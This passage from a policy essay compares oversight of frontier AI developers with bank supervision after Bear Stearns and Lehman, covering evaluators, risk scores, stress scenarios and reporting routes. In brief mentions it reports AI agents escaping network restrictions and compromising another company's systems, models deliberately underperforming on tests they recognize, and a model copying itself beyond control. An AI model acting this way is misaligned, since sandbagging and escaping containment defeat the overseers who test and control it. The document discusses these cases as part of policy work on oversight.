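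Who inspects the developers also matters. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes an Anthropic draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Private evaluators already have staff who can test models, while a government team would have to compete with developers' salaries to recruit them. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. Lawfare has discussed a third model, an industry body under a government agency, like the one that oversees broker-dealers. Such bodies also oversaw Bear's broker-dealers, but the cash that mattered was at the parent company.

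Government staff seem better suited to questions about money and customers. An evaluator hired to test models has little reason to read a cloud contract, and hospitals would hesitate to give a developer's contractor a list of their weaknesses.

### What to measure

Financial measures are the easy part. The overseer would want to know how much cash the developer can freely use, what it owes on each of the next 60 days, and what could allow a supplier to demand payment sooner. It should subtract from the cash any deposits that suppliers already hold, which Lehman did not do. A developer with several years of cash could report monthly and switch to daily reports once it had less than, say, six months' worth.

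Danger is much harder to measure. Mehta proposes a score called effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing used to train the model, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many users and systems it can reach. A and R each range from 0 to 1, relative to the leading models. If C is 100, A is 0.8 and R is 0.5, the score is 40. If the developer moves the model to a sealed test environment and R falls to 0.01, the score drops to 0.8.

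A sealed model's low score is justified only if the seal holds. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of another company's systems. A formula that treats a sealed model as harmless has much the same flaw as the SEC's liquidity test, which treated repo as funding that would always be available. Mehta anticipates this problem by requiring a minimum value of R for the most capable models, but someone still has to choose that minimum.

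Another of Mehta's measures counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, and weights each hour by the tester's independence and access. Full access to the model's internals counts as 1.0 and ordinary use from outside as 0.2. If a developer's staff have an independence weight of 0.3, they would score 300 for 1,000 hours with full access. Fully independent outsiders would score 200 for the same hours without special access, but 1,000 with full access. The weights are illustrative, but they show why an overseer should ask for better access before more hours.

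Mehta concedes that these are estimates built on estimates and could give false assurance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would instead have federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Nuclear facilities and biological laboratories already have such scales. The LessWrong essay, by contrast, concludes from the lack of an agreed measure that supervisors need wide discretion. That may be right for now, but discretion also makes it easier to put off a decision. Under any of these approaches, the overseer could start collecting incident records and test transcripts before anyone agreed on a score.

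Rosenbacke and colleagues have a simpler proposal, that developers publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A model can't be judged safe from either number, but if checking falls steadily further behind building, unresolved problems are probably passing from one model to the next.

### A scenario the developer did not choose

Lehman's stress tests gave opposite results under different assumptions, so the overseer should set the assumptions itself. A useful first scenario would assume that a developer loses half its revenue while its suppliers demand deposits and the government withdraws the developer's best model for 19 days, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

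Developers will object, with some justification, that a standard scenario fits none of them well. Banking regulators faced the same complaint about risk models and compromised. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank may use its own models, but the resulting figure for risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. Mehta would have developers publish both versions of the score for their models, and they could do the same for their cash. The overseer could then investigate any large gap between the two.

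A model may also notice that it is being tested. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse on evaluations they recognized. An overseer would need some tests the developer had never seen, and records of the model's ordinary work to compare with the test results.

### Getting results to whoever must act

The overseer that receives a warning need not be the agency that responds to it. Mehta proposes sending reports to a coordinator in the Commerce Department. The coordinator would sort them by severity and pass them to expert groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have written its first responses in advance. Neither of the two Commerce offices Mehta has in mind can currently require anyone to report. A warning about cash would need its own route, perhaps to the Treasury and the agencies responsible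 for the affected customers.

When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. Anthropic's draft bill would give evaluators 72 hours from the end of their assessment to report an imminent risk. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An evaluator who took that long to recognize an imminent risk could still meet the bill's deadline.

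The overseer could ask for an alert, marked as unconfirmed, at the first unexplained sign. This would produce false alarms, and officials might overreact to them. Officials should respond to an unconfirmed alert with a phone call or a visit, and issue orders only after somebody has checked the finding.

### Rehearsing the night

A rehearsal before March 2008 could have exposed the confusion over how long an emergency loan to Bear would last. Mehta proposes exercises that measure how long officials take to sort a report and how quickly anyone acts on it. Developers would also prepare plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model, like the "living wills" in which large banks explain how they could fail in an orderly way.

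Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to test their power to stop a model under independent observation, or to admit that they never have. Customers also need to practise working without the model. A hospital learns far more about its dependence by spending a day using a rival's model, or working on paper, than by filling in a questionnaire. Such tests carry some risk to patients, so hospitals should run them one at a time and on quiet days.

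### Making sure that findings lead to action

Bank supervision has a mixed record, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it. Silicon Valley Bank failed with 31 supervisory findings still open. Rosenbacke and colleagues add the case of Credit Suisse, where the Swiss regulator had broad powers and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, titled his paper *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*

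One remedy is to make someone responsible for each serious finding and set a deadline. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a process in which a concern goes first to a senior person at the developer, then to its board, then to an outside body that can stop certain actions, with a time limit at each stage. A rule that triggered action automatically would be harder to ignore but easier to game. A reasonable compromise is to require a decision. If a bank's cash or an AI system's test result crosses a set threshold, an official has, say, ten days to act or sign a statement explaining why not.

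Delays also cause problems under the MONITOR Act, because a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized an earlier framework that let developers go ahead if the government's evaluators missed a deadline, because the rule depended on the evaluators having enough staff to meet it. Requiring approval fixes this, but an understaffed agency would hold up harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

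The SAFE AI Act would let officials act before a model is released, since its evaluators would test models before internal use and the government could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The power would take effect long before most of the testing begins, so for up to 18 months officials might have to use it with little more information than they have now.

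Anthropic's draft would set a higher bar. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

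### A Thursday night

Suppose at 9 p.m. on a Thursday a developer tells the overseer that it cannot pay for its computing on Friday. It has lost a large customer, and its main cloud supplier has demanded a $2 billion deposit by noon under their contract. The developer has $400 million. Hospitals use its models to sort test results by urgency, and two federal agencies use them to process claims.

| What the overseer must know by morning | Whether it could find out overnight |
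|---|---|
| How much cash is free, and what falls due when | Mostly. The developer and its banks can give balances, but earlier reports would show what it has pledged |
| What the supplier may do after a missed payment | Yes, if someone sends the full contract and a lawyer reads it |
| Who else would lose money if the developer failed | In part. The developer knows its own lenders, but not how much they can afford to lose |
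| Which hospitals and agencies use the models | Direct customers only. Finding those that buy through another software company takes weeks |
| How long each one can work safely without them | Only in advance |
| Whether a rival's model could take over | Spare capacity, perhaps. Whether the replacement works safely, only in advance |
| What it would cost to run the essential services alone, and whether that is technically possible | Only in advance |
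| Who may lawfully pay, or give orders | Only in advance |
| Who would guard the models if the security staff left | Only in advance |

Without the last five answers, officials would seem to have to choose between finding $2 billion by noon and letting the hospitals lose the service.

Now suppose the overseer has prepared and knows that computing for all customers costs $15 million a day, that the hospitals and agencies account for a tenth of this, and that the developer needs another $5 million a day for staff and other basic costs. If the developer stops its research and serves only the essential customers, it spends $6.5 million a day, and its $400 million lasts about 61 days, compared with 20 days if it keeps serving everyone. Even if it filed for bankruptcy, it could probably keep its computing by paying for what it used from then on. The hospitals would have time to move, and the government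 might not have to lend anything.

This depends on details that are easy to get wrong. If the supplier already holds $350 million of the cash as a deposit, the remaining $50 million lasts less than eight days. The developer's systems may not let it serve hospitals separately, and engineers may leave when they hear the news. The overseer would also have to decide when to warn the hospitals, knowing that a warning might leak and drive other customers away. A rehearsal could establish whether the systems can serve hospitals separately, and at least give officials practice in handling staff departures and timing the warning.

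### Where the comparison with Bear fails

Mehta lists several ways AI differs from banking. Accountants can check a bank's assets against its debts, but nothing similar constrains a developer's description of what its models can do. Lenders constantly reprice a bank's debt as their view of the risk changes, but no market does this for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's shares now have a price, but it mostly reflects the profits investors expect.

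The case for inspection is also weaker for AI. Bear's treasurer knew roughly how much cash the firm had, so the Federal Reserve's problem was getting him to disclose this. An AI developer, however, may not know what its model can do, as OpenAI's slow discovery suggests. An overseer with the right to see everything the developer has would then get only the developer's mistaken view, so it would have to run its own tests.

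AI also has no lender of last resort. The government could create a partial substitute by paying cloud companies to reserve computing for essential services, as it stockpiles medicines. That would help with an unpaid bill or a broken service, but not with a model that had copied itself outside the developer's control or a weapon that someone had already built with a model's help. The Federal Reserve could undo some of the effects of a run by replacing the lenders who left, so acting late was tolerable. With the worst AI dangers, officials would have to act before the harm occurred, on weaker evidence.

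Withdrawing a dangerous model early also harms people, because the hospitals that use it lose access. The overseer needs the same list of customers and replacements for a withdrawal as for an unpaid bill, which is a good reason to collect that list first.

### Secrets, rescues and capture

Developers fear that inspectors will leak their secrets, and Wills accepts that supervisors would become a target for hackers. The LessWrong essay proposes keeping the most sensitive work at the developer's offices, so that supervisors never hold their own copy of a model. Mehta proposes collecting evidence of what a model can do and how well the developer protects it, without taking the model or its users' data. The financial reports require no technical secrets, but the list of hospitals would show an attacker which developer to hit. The overseer should limit who can see the list and share with each agency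 only the part it needs.

Another objection is that watching a firm implies a promise to rescue it. The New York Fed had a similar worry in 1992, but the Federal Reserve later rescued Bear without ever having supervised it. Some evidence also suggests that official attention can be unwelcome. The insurer MetLife sued to escape designation by the council of regulators and won in 2016. It probably would not have sued if the implied promise had been worth more to it than the burden.

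The overseer could reduce the expectation of a rescue by promising only to keep essential services running, and by saying in advance that shareholders and lenders would bear the losses. Lenders might not believe this, but it would be more credible if the overseer had shown in a rehearsal that hospitals could switch away from the company, because officials would then have less reason to save it.

Capture is the hardest of the three objections to answer. Supervisors who spend years inside a company may come to adopt its views, or hope to work there. Hill adds that if developers choose their evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the result closely resembles an internal compliance department. She also notes that constant supervision is expensive and may protect large firms from smaller rivals.

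The LessWrong essay reproduces a list of remedies from Wills's longer work, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining one they supervised, and examining one issue at several companies together. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a common fund, so that no developer could punish an evaluator for criticizing it. Wills's list also includes dividing the job among several agencies, because a company would find it harder to capture all of them. But separate agencies can withhold information from each other, as the SEC and the Federal Reserve each did with information on Lehman that the other needed. If Congress divides the work, it should at least give every agency the same data automatically.

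Mehta raises the opposite danger, that an administration could use the overseer's access to punish a developer it dislikes or to demand help with surveillance. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June makes this a serious concern. Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the data, access to the courts, and an expiry date for the overseer's powers unless Congress renews them. But an expiry date would also let a well-funded industry end the supervision by persuading Congress not to renew those powers.
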